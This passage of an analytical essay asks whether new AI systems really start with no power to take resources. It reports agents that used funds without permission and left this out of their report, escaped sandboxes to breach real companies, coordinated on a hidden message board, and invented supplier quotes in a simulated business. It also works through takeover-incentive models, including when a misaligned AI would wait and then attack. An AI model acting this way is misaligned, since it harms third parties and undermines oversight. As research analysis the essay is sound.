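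Trade could give humans and AIs less reason to fight. If an AI can sell its work and keep the proceeds, both sides gain from many small bargains and lose those gains if they fight. Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the right to trade like this to promising them good treatment, because people have a continuing reason to honour a bargain that benefits them but might break a promise that only burdens them.

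Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of winning an AI 100 units of whatever it wants, and the AI gets nothing if the attack fails. The expected value of attacking is 10 units. An AI that can't own anything gets nothing from peace, so it attacks. But if an AI expects to earn and keep 1 unit a year for 20 years, peace is worth 20 units to it, so it trades.

The same example shows why critics might worry. If the AI's chance of winning were 30%, the attack would be worth 30, and the right to earn 20 wouldn't stop it. The AI's savings might also raise its chance from 10% to 30%, since it could spend them on computing time, copies or human help. In Gans's model, an endowment can replace starting strength, and property rights would give an AI a lawful way to build one. A government could cap what AIs may own or tax their savings, but either restriction would also make peace worth less to the AI.

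An AI's rights can also affect its choices only if it trusts that they will last. A legislature that grants property rights to AIs could repeal them after the next election, and the laws in Idaho and Utah suggest that repeal would have supporters. Companies can offer more reassurance to human investors, who vote, hire lawyers and can move their money abroad. An AI that can do none of these things has to rely on people's interest in continuing to trade with it, which would weaken if a cheaper AI offered the same service.

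Developers would also object. A company that spends billions of dollars training a model expects to keep what the model earns, and it might not train another if it had to bargain with that model over wages. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would have to leave developers a large enough share of the earnings to make training worthwhile.

It is also unclear who the owner would be. If a court awarded Claude $1,000, the money might belong to the trained model, to the agent that did the work, or to all 30,000 agents running at the time. If the agent that did the work finished its task and shut down before the payment arrived, a bank would need to know which of the others, if any, could withdraw the money.

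## What recent AI systems have been able to obtain

AI systems have so far earned little money. Anthropic and others have let them run shops, and most of the shops lost money at first. These experiments bear on the first half of Gans's premise, that a new AI can't get resources away from the people who hold them. But an AI might also persuade people to hand over resources, or break into a computer and steal what is there, and current systems seem to be better at both than at running a shop.

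### Trade

An honest sale takes nothing from anyone against their will, so even a rich shopkeeper could have zero strength in the jungle. Profits matter because they add to an endowment. In the earlier example with an entry cost, an AI with zero strength could still end up with everything if it started with enough money, and a successful business is one way to get that money.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The model had a web search tool, a place to keep notes, a way to talk to customers, and control over prices, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Project Vend*. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic employees goaded the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. By December 2025, newer models and tools had made the shop profitable, according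 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but legal problems and manipulation by customers still hampered it.

A similar kiosk in The Wall Street Journal's offices did worse. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reports. Reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This is good evidence for the other half of Gans's premise, that a new AI can't protect what it has.

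In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped Anthropic with its office shop, opened a real store in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired some of them. Luna also found painters and other contractors online, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the rules it had written.

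Luna's power to dismiss staff depends on Andon Labs, which signed the lease, got the permits and legally employs the staff, and whose human team deals with personnel matters. Like a shift manager, Luna can dismiss a shop assistant because the owner will back the decision. If Andon Labs told the staff to ignore Luna's messages, Luna would have no way to make them obey.

After five months, Luna's shop had a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, below the $500 or so a day that Luna had estimated the shop needed to break even. One reason for the shortfall may be that the shop charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

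The true losses are probably larger. The remaining budget and the revenue imply that Luna spent about $60,000. But five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the AI model that runs Luna cost about $20,000. That would leave very little for wages and stock, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these costs separately.

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, which makes it easier to compare them. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the set-up, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year while some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

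Each run of the simulation starts with $500. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in July 2026, finishing with an average of $11,182. That is about 22 times what it started with, so an AI can grow a small sum of money, at least in a simulation, though Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make around $63,000.

Some of the methods weren't honest trade. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices in a version of the test where several models compete. Opus 5 also joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two. A supplier who lowers his price because of a made-up quote hasn't freely agreed to the lower price, so part of the discount is arguably appropriation. This was a small part of the business,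 and the suppliers were simulated, whereas a real supplier could ask to see the quote.

Newer models aren't always better at keeping their money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent suppliers. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". Opus 4.8 was also the more honest of the two, as the post found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in it.

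A program with money can pay people to do physical work that it can't do itself. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose AI managers could pay the company a fee for help with physical jobs such as restocking.

### Persuasion

In his 2018 column, Gans allowed that power might be an ability to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on that ability, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy, such as a proposed British law, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to change their minds, and rated the policy again.

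To give the human persuaders a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They later gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

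| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. (It did no worse, either. An AI that argues as well as a coached world champion is hardly powerless, even with the brakes on.)

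In the fourth experiment, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised an extra 21.3p per person, more than three times the extra 6.6p that professional canvassers from a British fundraising company raised.

But 21p isn't much. At ten minutes a conversation, an AI talking to one person at a time would raise about £1.28 an hour, though it could talk to thousands at once if that many people wanted to. The £1 limit also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary fundraising. When the same company raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, its donors gave an average of about £36. Nobody knows whether the AI would keep its threefold advantage if people had to give £36 of their own money rather than part of a bonus they had just received.

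The money also went to Save the Children, so the AI influenced where resources went without gaining any for itself, and the researchers had told it to raise the money. To count towards the AI's strength, the donations would have to go somewhere it could use them. That seemingly small change to the instructions might change the results a lot, since people may be more willing to help sick children than to help a computer program.

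Whether persuasion is appropriation depends on how the AI does it. If the AI gets someone to donate by making a false claim, it has to some extent tricked her out of her money, but if it gave her accurate facts, she donated freely. In the policy experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner had made things up.

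Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's average effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

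How much this matters depends on what the AI wants from people. An AI that wants money needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through, while one that wants someone to keep a server running in his garage for a year needs it to last the whole year. The effect would also have to last in Karnofsky's human allies, who hold property on an AI's behalf. An AI could keep talking to its allies, but the researchers say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. The effect would presumably fade if an ally stopped reading the AI's messages.

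### Breaking into computers

Computer intrusion is closer to what happens in the jungle, because the computer's owner doesn't consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test how well AI models can attack such networks. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

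In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the older version's score on The Last Ones.

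In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, though AISI says it is unclear whether they are exceptions or part of a new, faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limits.

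But the test conditions favored the attacker. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least some small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in, but says it can't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Under the ratio form of the contest models, an attack on an undefended network should always succeed. The older version of Mythos Preview still failed seven times out of ten, so the network itself must have been an obstacle. Active defenders would be a further obstacle, and AISI says it is working on tests that include them.

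### What AI agents took without permission

AI agents have also obtained things outside simulations, usually while their developers were training or testing them:

- In June 2026 an OpenAI research model with internet access but no money for a network fee paid the fee with test tokens from an account it didn't own, and kept none of the tokens for itself, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.
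- In July OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and also reached an account at another service and systems belonging to a customer of a third company, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- An Anthropic model in cybersecurity training got onto the internet and broke into three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*.
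- In an AISI test that included live internet access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that nobody had authorised while looking for a way into the simulated network, OpenAI says.
- OpenAI agents took over a public German wiki and used it as a message board, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The test tokens had no market value, and none went to another wallet. The account lost only the fee, as The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* explains. The incident is still valuable evidence against the zero-strength premise. The AI had no funds of its own, which is the position Gans describes, yet it used something that belonged to someone else without asking, which an agent at s = 0 can't do.

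In Gans's model, the AI would have moved up slightly in rank, to a strength just above zero, by becoming able to take from the weakest person. But that person held nothing of value, so the AI would have gained no resources to use for the next step. The incident does resemble Gans's assumption that the first step up requires no resources, because the account was so poorly protected that almost anyone could have used it.

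The agent asked whether using the funds was ethical and decided that they were effectively abandoned and worthless, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. But it also left the borrowed funds out of its final report, as Digital Trends notes. Protos reports that OpenAI concluded a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent. The same behavior could lead a model to take something its owner still wants.

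The Hugging Face breach is much stronger evidence that AI agents can take things, because Hugging Face is a real technology company and AISI's network was simulated. The agents also worked together. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine the attack, and their report focuses on the secret message board the agents used to collaborate, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it meant to isolate agents from one another in most of its training and testing. So copies can sometimes coordinate even when their developer has tried to separate them, and a model that rules out coalitions would not account for this.

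These systems hadn't been around for long, which weakens the defense that Gans's zero applies only at the moment of creation. The model that used the test tokens was still in training, and the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident was a new research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If a system can take things before its training is over, it is false that new AIs can't take anything, unless "new" means a system that hasn't yet done any tasks.

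A better defence of Gans is that people had supplied nearly everything the agents used. Developers trained them to write code and find weaknesses, gave them computers to work on, and left a route to the internet open, usually by mistake. In a properly sealed environment, the same models would have obtained nothing outside it. That is a good reason to say that the agents' strength depended on access, but their strength was still above zero, because they took from victims who had supplied nothing.

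### Running without an owner

An AI that takes something while running on its developer's computers still depends on its developer. It can reach into other people's systems, but shutting down the developer's computers stops it. To become independent, it would need a working copy of itself on a machine whose owner wouldn't switch it off, and money or stolen access to keep that copy running.

AISI's simulated attacks cover part of this, since a model that controls a network might be able to use its computers. But the exercise ends with the takeover, so it doesn't test whether the model could install itself on the captured machines or keep control when defenders try to remove it. A large model also needs much more powerful hardware than a small company usually has in its offices, so an AI could control every computer on a network and still be unable to run on them.

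Luna's accounts give a rough idea of the alternative, which is paying rent. Its shop took in about $20,000 in five months, and the AI itself cost about the same. Even if someone else had paid for the premises, the staff and everything on the shelves, Luna would barely have earned enough to pay for its own operation. A program that sold software or advice might do better than one that sells candles, since it wouldn't need a shop. It would still need a person or a company to hold its bank account. (Luna has applied for credit, according to bzh.life, but its lease and permits come from Andon Labs.)

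An AI that stole computing time would avoid paying for it for a while. The charges would fall on the machines' owner, and a sudden rise in electricity or cloud bills is one of the more likely ways for the owner to notice. The AI could keep each victim's increase small by spreading itself across many victims, but that would take more break-ins, and each one would risk discovery.

### Weak targets and strong ones

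In the jungle's terms, current AI systems plainly outrank some people and organisations, at least when the systems have internet access and their targets are poorly secured. Their exact rank is hard to state, because a system might be able to break into a badly protected company but still let a journalist persuade it to give away its stock.

An attacker is much more likely to succeed when it has many possible targets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of taking over any one badly defended network, as the older version of Mythos Preview did in AISI's test. If it tries five such networks and the attempts are independent, it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance per network is 60%, that rises to about 99%. An AI that can use any network only has to break into the worst defended one, but other networks' weak defenses don't help it if it needs a particular, well-guarded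 network.

Engadget lists several US federal agencies and Australia's Medicare portal among the targets of recent AI agents. An agent that gets into a government website has not defeated the government, which can still seize the computers the agent runs on, arrest the people helping it, and order companies to cut it off. None of these incidents tested an AI against that kind of response.

The developer has fewer powers than a state, but it has the most useful one, since it runs the computers. In the token case and the Hugging Face breach, the agents were still working from systems that OpenAI controlled. Neither case shows any lasting strength, meaning something an AI could go on using after its owner objects. The agent with the test tokens didn't try to keep any. In the breaches, whether the agents kept anything depends on whether they left a way back in, and no one could say they had unless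 stolen passwords or hidden accounts turned up.

Gans's assumption of zero strength is therefore wrong about what a new AI can take, though still roughly right about how much of it the AI can keep. The claim about keeping assumes that the developer is paying attention. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios. It didn't discover the use of the test tokens until 25 September, almost three months later. During that time, the agent's strength against OpenAI made no practical difference, because OpenAI wasn't trying to stop it.

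The public record is also incomplete. OpenAI says its disclosures aren't meant to show how often such incidents happen, and METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, because OpenAI asked them to cover that period. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover incidents like these. If an AI did keep something it had obtained, its developer might not notice, or might not have to disclose it.

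## Whether a weak start reduces the incentive to seek power

What an AI has reason to do today depends partly on how strong it expects to become, so an AI that can't yet keep what it takes may still have reason to seek power. The best-known story of an AI takeover begins with a weak AI. If every new AI can take things but not keep them, Gans's premise is roughly true where it matters most, because such an AI has little hope of ending up with the world's resources while it stays that weak.

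### Cooperating while weak

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a scenario he calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI has a goal that conflicts with its makers' wishes. While the AI is weak, it behaves well because it understands that people would otherwise retrain or delete it, and it gets better at behaving well as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it turns on people without warning.

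The scenario in which an AI pretends to be helpful until it can take over assumes that the AI starts out weak. An AI that was more powerful than everyone else from the start would gain nothing by pretending. The scenario also assumes that the AI understands its situation, expects to become stronger, and cares enough about the future to wait. An AI that only wanted to finish a spreadsheet this afternoon, for example, would have no use for a takeover next year.

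If Bostrom is right, we can learn little from a weak AI's good behaviour about what it would do if it were strong. Suppose one AI in ten is treacherous, and people watch all of them for a year. If none of the treacherous ones misbehave in that time, an AI with a clean record still has a 10% chance of being treacherous. If half of them do, the chance falls to about 5%.

The best reply is that an AI will probably be bad at deception before it is good at it, just as small children lie before they can lie well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still running on OpenAI's computers and didn't wait for a safer position, so people found out what such agents might do. Such warnings are valuable, but they may not continue. If a developer retrains every AI it catches, the remaining AIs will include both honest ones and ones that are careful enough not to get caught.

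Developers can also stage false opportunities, such as a poorly guarded password to a fake bank, to see whether the AI takes them. An AI that suspects a trap may behave well during the test and badly elsewhere. But if it can't tell false opportunities from real ones, it has a reason to pass up both.

### Whether one system could outgrow the world

How long an AI would have to wait depends on how fast it could grow. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could start small and quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

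Yudkowsky's case builds on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a clever enough machine could raise its own intelligence, and that each improvement would help it find the next. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explains that Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and that it would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are larger but broadly similar in design, and the difference was enough for humans to build cities while chimpanzees didn't.

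If growth is fast enough, a small start makes little difference. Suppose a project begins with a millionth of everyone else's resources and doubles in size relative to them every month. It catches up in about 20 months. If it begins a thousand times smaller, it needs only ten more months. Only a project that starts at exactly zero would never catch up, because doubling zero still gives zero. But if each doubling takes ten years, the project that begins with a millionth needs about 200 years to catch up, which gives people plenty of time to notice.

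Hanson argued that a single project would gain an advantage over its rivals only slowly. New ideas and tools come from many people and firms that rely on one another, so a project that kept to itself would have to reinvent most of what it could have bought. If it traded instead, its improvements would spread to its rivals. He also thought that intelligence depends more on a very large stock of useful knowledge than on a few deep insights, so no single discovery was likely to put one team far ahead.

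AI development has so far looked more like Hanson's picture in one respect, since the leading models come from several large companies that buy chips from the same suppliers and rarely stay ahead of one another for long. But these companies have started using AIs to do some of their research, which is the process Yudkowsky described. And even if Hanson is right that no single AI will outgrow the world, a large number of AIs could grow stronger together.

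### Low odds and the value of cooperation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for instrumental convergence in 2008, calling tendencies such as self-preservation "basic AI drives". Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the drives are less threatening when an AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success also gives the AI less motive to fight, just as someone with a decent job would do better to keep working than to attempt a bank robbery with a 1% chance of getting away with it.

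Shulman therefore compares what the AI can expect from cooperation with what it can expect from aggression, including the times when aggression fails. If p is the chance of success, W the value of winning, F the value of failing and b the value of cooperating, the AI attacks when

pW + (1 − p)F > b.

A weak start lowers p, which by itself would reduce the incentive to seek power, but the AI can also wait until p is higher.

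The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Shulman or anyone else discussed here. A successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, and a failed takeover or being replaced is worth 0. Lasting cooperation is worth b, which already accounts for the risk of replacement. An attempt today has a 1% chance of success, and an attempt in a year has a 40% chance. There is a 50% chance that the developer replaces the AI before then.

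| Choice | Calculation | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a takeover now | 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 |
| Wait a year, then attempt it | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Cooperate for good | b | b |

The AI waits and then attempts a takeover if b is 0.1, and it cooperates if b is 0.3. It does not attack today in either case, so its weak start protects people for a year. But during that year, a waiting AI and a cooperating AI may behave identically.

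The effect of a weak start therefore depends on how the AI's chance of success changes. If it stayed at 1%, the AI would cooperate whenever b was above 0.01. If it were already 25%, an AI with b = 0.1 would attack at once, because the expected payoff of 0.25 is higher than the 0.2 it could get by waiting.

Frequent replacement makes waiting less attractive, which can lead an AI either to cooperate or to attack immediately. If the chance of replacement rises to 80%, waiting is worth only 0.08, so the AI with b at 0.1 now cooperates. But if it rises to 99%, waiting is worth 0.004, and an AI that gets nothing from cooperation does best by attacking today, even with a 1% chance of success. Frequent replacement could also lower b, the value of cooperation, because b includes the risk of being replaced.

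Making failure worse has a clearer effect. If a failed takeover were worth −0.5 instead of 0, an attempt in a year would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and waiting for it would be worth 0.05. The AI with b = 0.1 would then cooperate.

Shulman suggests two ways to make cooperation more attractive relative to aggression if nobody can build reliably safe AIs. Developers could build AIs whose demands are easy to satisfy, and people could commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. An AI that wants a thousand paperclips a year is easy to satisfy, as long as it trusts people to keep delivering them. But Bostrom's example of an AI that can never finish counting its paperclips suggests that a modest goal may not stay easy to satisfy.

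The comparison also assumes that the AI estimates its chances fairly well. An AI with a 1% chance of winning might believe its chance is 50% and attack. It would probably lose, but it could still do a lot of damage.

### When takeover is easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller account of these incentives in 2024. On his account, an AI must be able to make plans, follow them through and recognise that takeover is an option. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help. For example, taking over the world won't help an AI deliver coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

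In Carlsmith's account, an AI that meets these conditions still has to weigh how content it would be without a takeover, how much more it would gain from one, how strongly it objects to the steps involved, how bad failure would be, and how likely it is to succeed. He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that the AI can take over very easily, by many different routes, with almost no chance of failure.

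That assumption makes most of the other considerations irrelevant. If conquering the world takes almost no effort or risk, even an AI told to make at least one paperclip might do it to make sure the paperclip exists. Giving the AI a strong aversion to lying wouldn't help much either, because with hundreds of routes to choose from, it could pick one that involved no lies, or none that it counted as lies.

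A weaker AI has fewer ways to take power. If it could take over only by breaking into data centres, a strong aversion to breaking into computers would be enough to stop it, even if it had no other scruples. The aversion would only have to outweigh what the AI expected to gain, which is small if success is unlikely, so it wouldn't have to be perfectly designed.

One reply is that the weak AIs will eventually give way to strong ones that can take over easily, and the classic argument would apply to those. Carlsmith partly accepts this, but points out that the weaker AIs come first. They could help people improve computer security and work out how to make the later AIs safe. That would only work if people could trust research done by an AI that may just be waiting for a better chance to take power.

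### What power-seeking predicts

Shulman and Carlsmith both need to know how much an AI would gain from power, but not exactly what it wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict if we know almost nothing about an AI's goals.

Tarsney's agent chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power lets the agent improve its chances of achieving its goals, whatever they are, as more money might, the agent will almost certainly choose that position and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

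Even a very weak AI could have a reason to accept a tiny risk in return for more computing time, so a weak start doesn't remove the incentive to gain power. But a weak start can make each step too risky to be worth taking.

Many positions are also hard to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent in a defensive position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent in an ambitious position can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

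An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the defensive position, because there it can avoid the disaster completely. The ambitious position would leave a 1/6 chance of disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the ambitious position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to seek unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could avoid this problem.

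The problem nearly disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position could be better for any goal. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents too, unless they can already expect very good results without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. But in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power, we may not be able to predict much about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful. A new AI with zero strength, surrounded by governments, companies and other AIs, is in this second kind of world.

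This supports arguments that rely on a weak start, but Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI would be to seek power when it has a poor chance of success and would lose a lot by failing. He also points out that we don't need a precise prediction to be worried, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be bad enough.

One person can have power in Tarsney's sense, as with Turner and colleagues' POWER, without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's.

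### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments about AI takeover shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger one, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

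Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob anyone, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would help him with many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will build misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be very slight. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to enslave anyone. For misalignment to lead to catastrophe, the AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people might lose.

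Thorstad doubts that the usual causes of misalignment would make it that extreme. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do with tools and a difficult task. The OpenAI agent that used someone else's test tokens also considered the ethics first. But the tokens were worthless, and taking them is far less harmful than giving everyone cancer, so the agent's behaviour doesn't refute Thorstad either.

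Thorstad also challenges the use of Turner and colleagues' theorems, which imply that most goals are best served by keeping options open and therefore by avoiding shutdown. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an AI can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals are best served by going there. Either this is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an AI will do. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second conclusion.

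He adds that a goal being possible doesn't make it likely. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a well-brought-up person doesn't need luck to avoid harming her. Similarly, training might make terrible goals very unlikely, even if many are possible.

The best reply is that a catastrophe may not require a wide range of agents to seek power. Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad discusses, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people. If one AI in a thousand had catastrophic goals and could act on them, it would be dangerous even if the other 999 had harmless goals. A weak start would still matter a great deal in that case, because the other 999 might be able to help stop the dangerous one.

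### Trade, theft and punishment

Even an AI that cares nothing for people may gain more by trading with them than by stealing from them. Thompson sets aside Gans's argument about fearful parent AIs and uses a simple game to work out when this would happen. In the game, a superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, perhaps by cutting its electricity, limiting its computing time or taking away its internet access.

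The AI would most like to steal and go unpunished, but it would rather trade than be punished for stealing. The threat of punishment works only if people would carry it out, and they will do that only if punishing the theft leaves them better off than letting it pass.

Suppose unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade 6 and punished theft −5. People lose 8 if they let a theft pass and 3 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish theft, and the AI can see this, so it trades. If they would lose 12 by punishing the AI, they will let the theft pass, so it steals. Thompson points out that people may reasonably tolerate some thefts for this reason, just as a shop may not prosecute someone who steals a chocolate bar.

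In the game, a misaligned AI can be quite powerful and still do no harm. Its strength only has to stay low enough that people can punish it without losing too much themselves, which is a much weaker requirement than zero strength. But in the game, people always notice a theft. With the same numbers, stealing is worthwhile for the AI if its chance of getting caught is below about 27%. A stronger AI may not need to resist punishment if it is better at hiding its thefts.

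If the AI becomes too strong to punish, Thompson doesn't think all is lost. Where several such AIs control different places, people can move to one that takes less, so each has a reason to hold back. Where a single AI controls everything, it may behave like a king who taxes his subjects instead of ruining them, because ruined subjects produce less. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything today, T what it gets from a year's tax, and s what it can steal in each later year once people have given up producing much. If a reward next year is worth δ times as much to it as the same reward now, it prefers to tax when

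δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S at 10, T at 6 and s at 2, it taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital superintelligence to be patient because people could back it up and it has no natural lifespan. An AI that expects its developer or a rival to replace it soon would have less reason to be patient.

Even an AI that gets only one chance to steal can't take zinc that nobody has produced yet. People could choose to produce only enough for themselves until the AI paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't persuade to think about the future.

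The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the AI needs what people produce. Thompson replies that even an AI that was better at mundane jobs could gain by leaving them to people and spending its time on more valuable work, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off hiring one. But this comparison leaves out the land and energy that keep people alive. If an AI could get more from those resources than from people's work, it would have no reason to keep them working.

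### Bargaining with a rising power

Thompson's punishments work best while the AI is weak, which gives people a reason to use them early. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies this problem with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. He considers AIs that have roughly human-level power and can act together. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have little or no need to bargain with us.

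War destroys resources, so both sides should normally prefer a deal. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side can then expect 50% × 80% = 40% of the resources from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

Deals become harder when one side is getting stronger. The declining side knows its rival will be able to demand more later, whatever they agree to now. It may attack while it can still win, and the rising side may see this coming and strike first. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

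The size of the shift matters. Suppose people and AIs are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's resources and leave the rest to the winner. People have a 99% chance of winning a war this year, so fighting now is worth 0.99 × 0.8 × 2, or about 1.58, to them.

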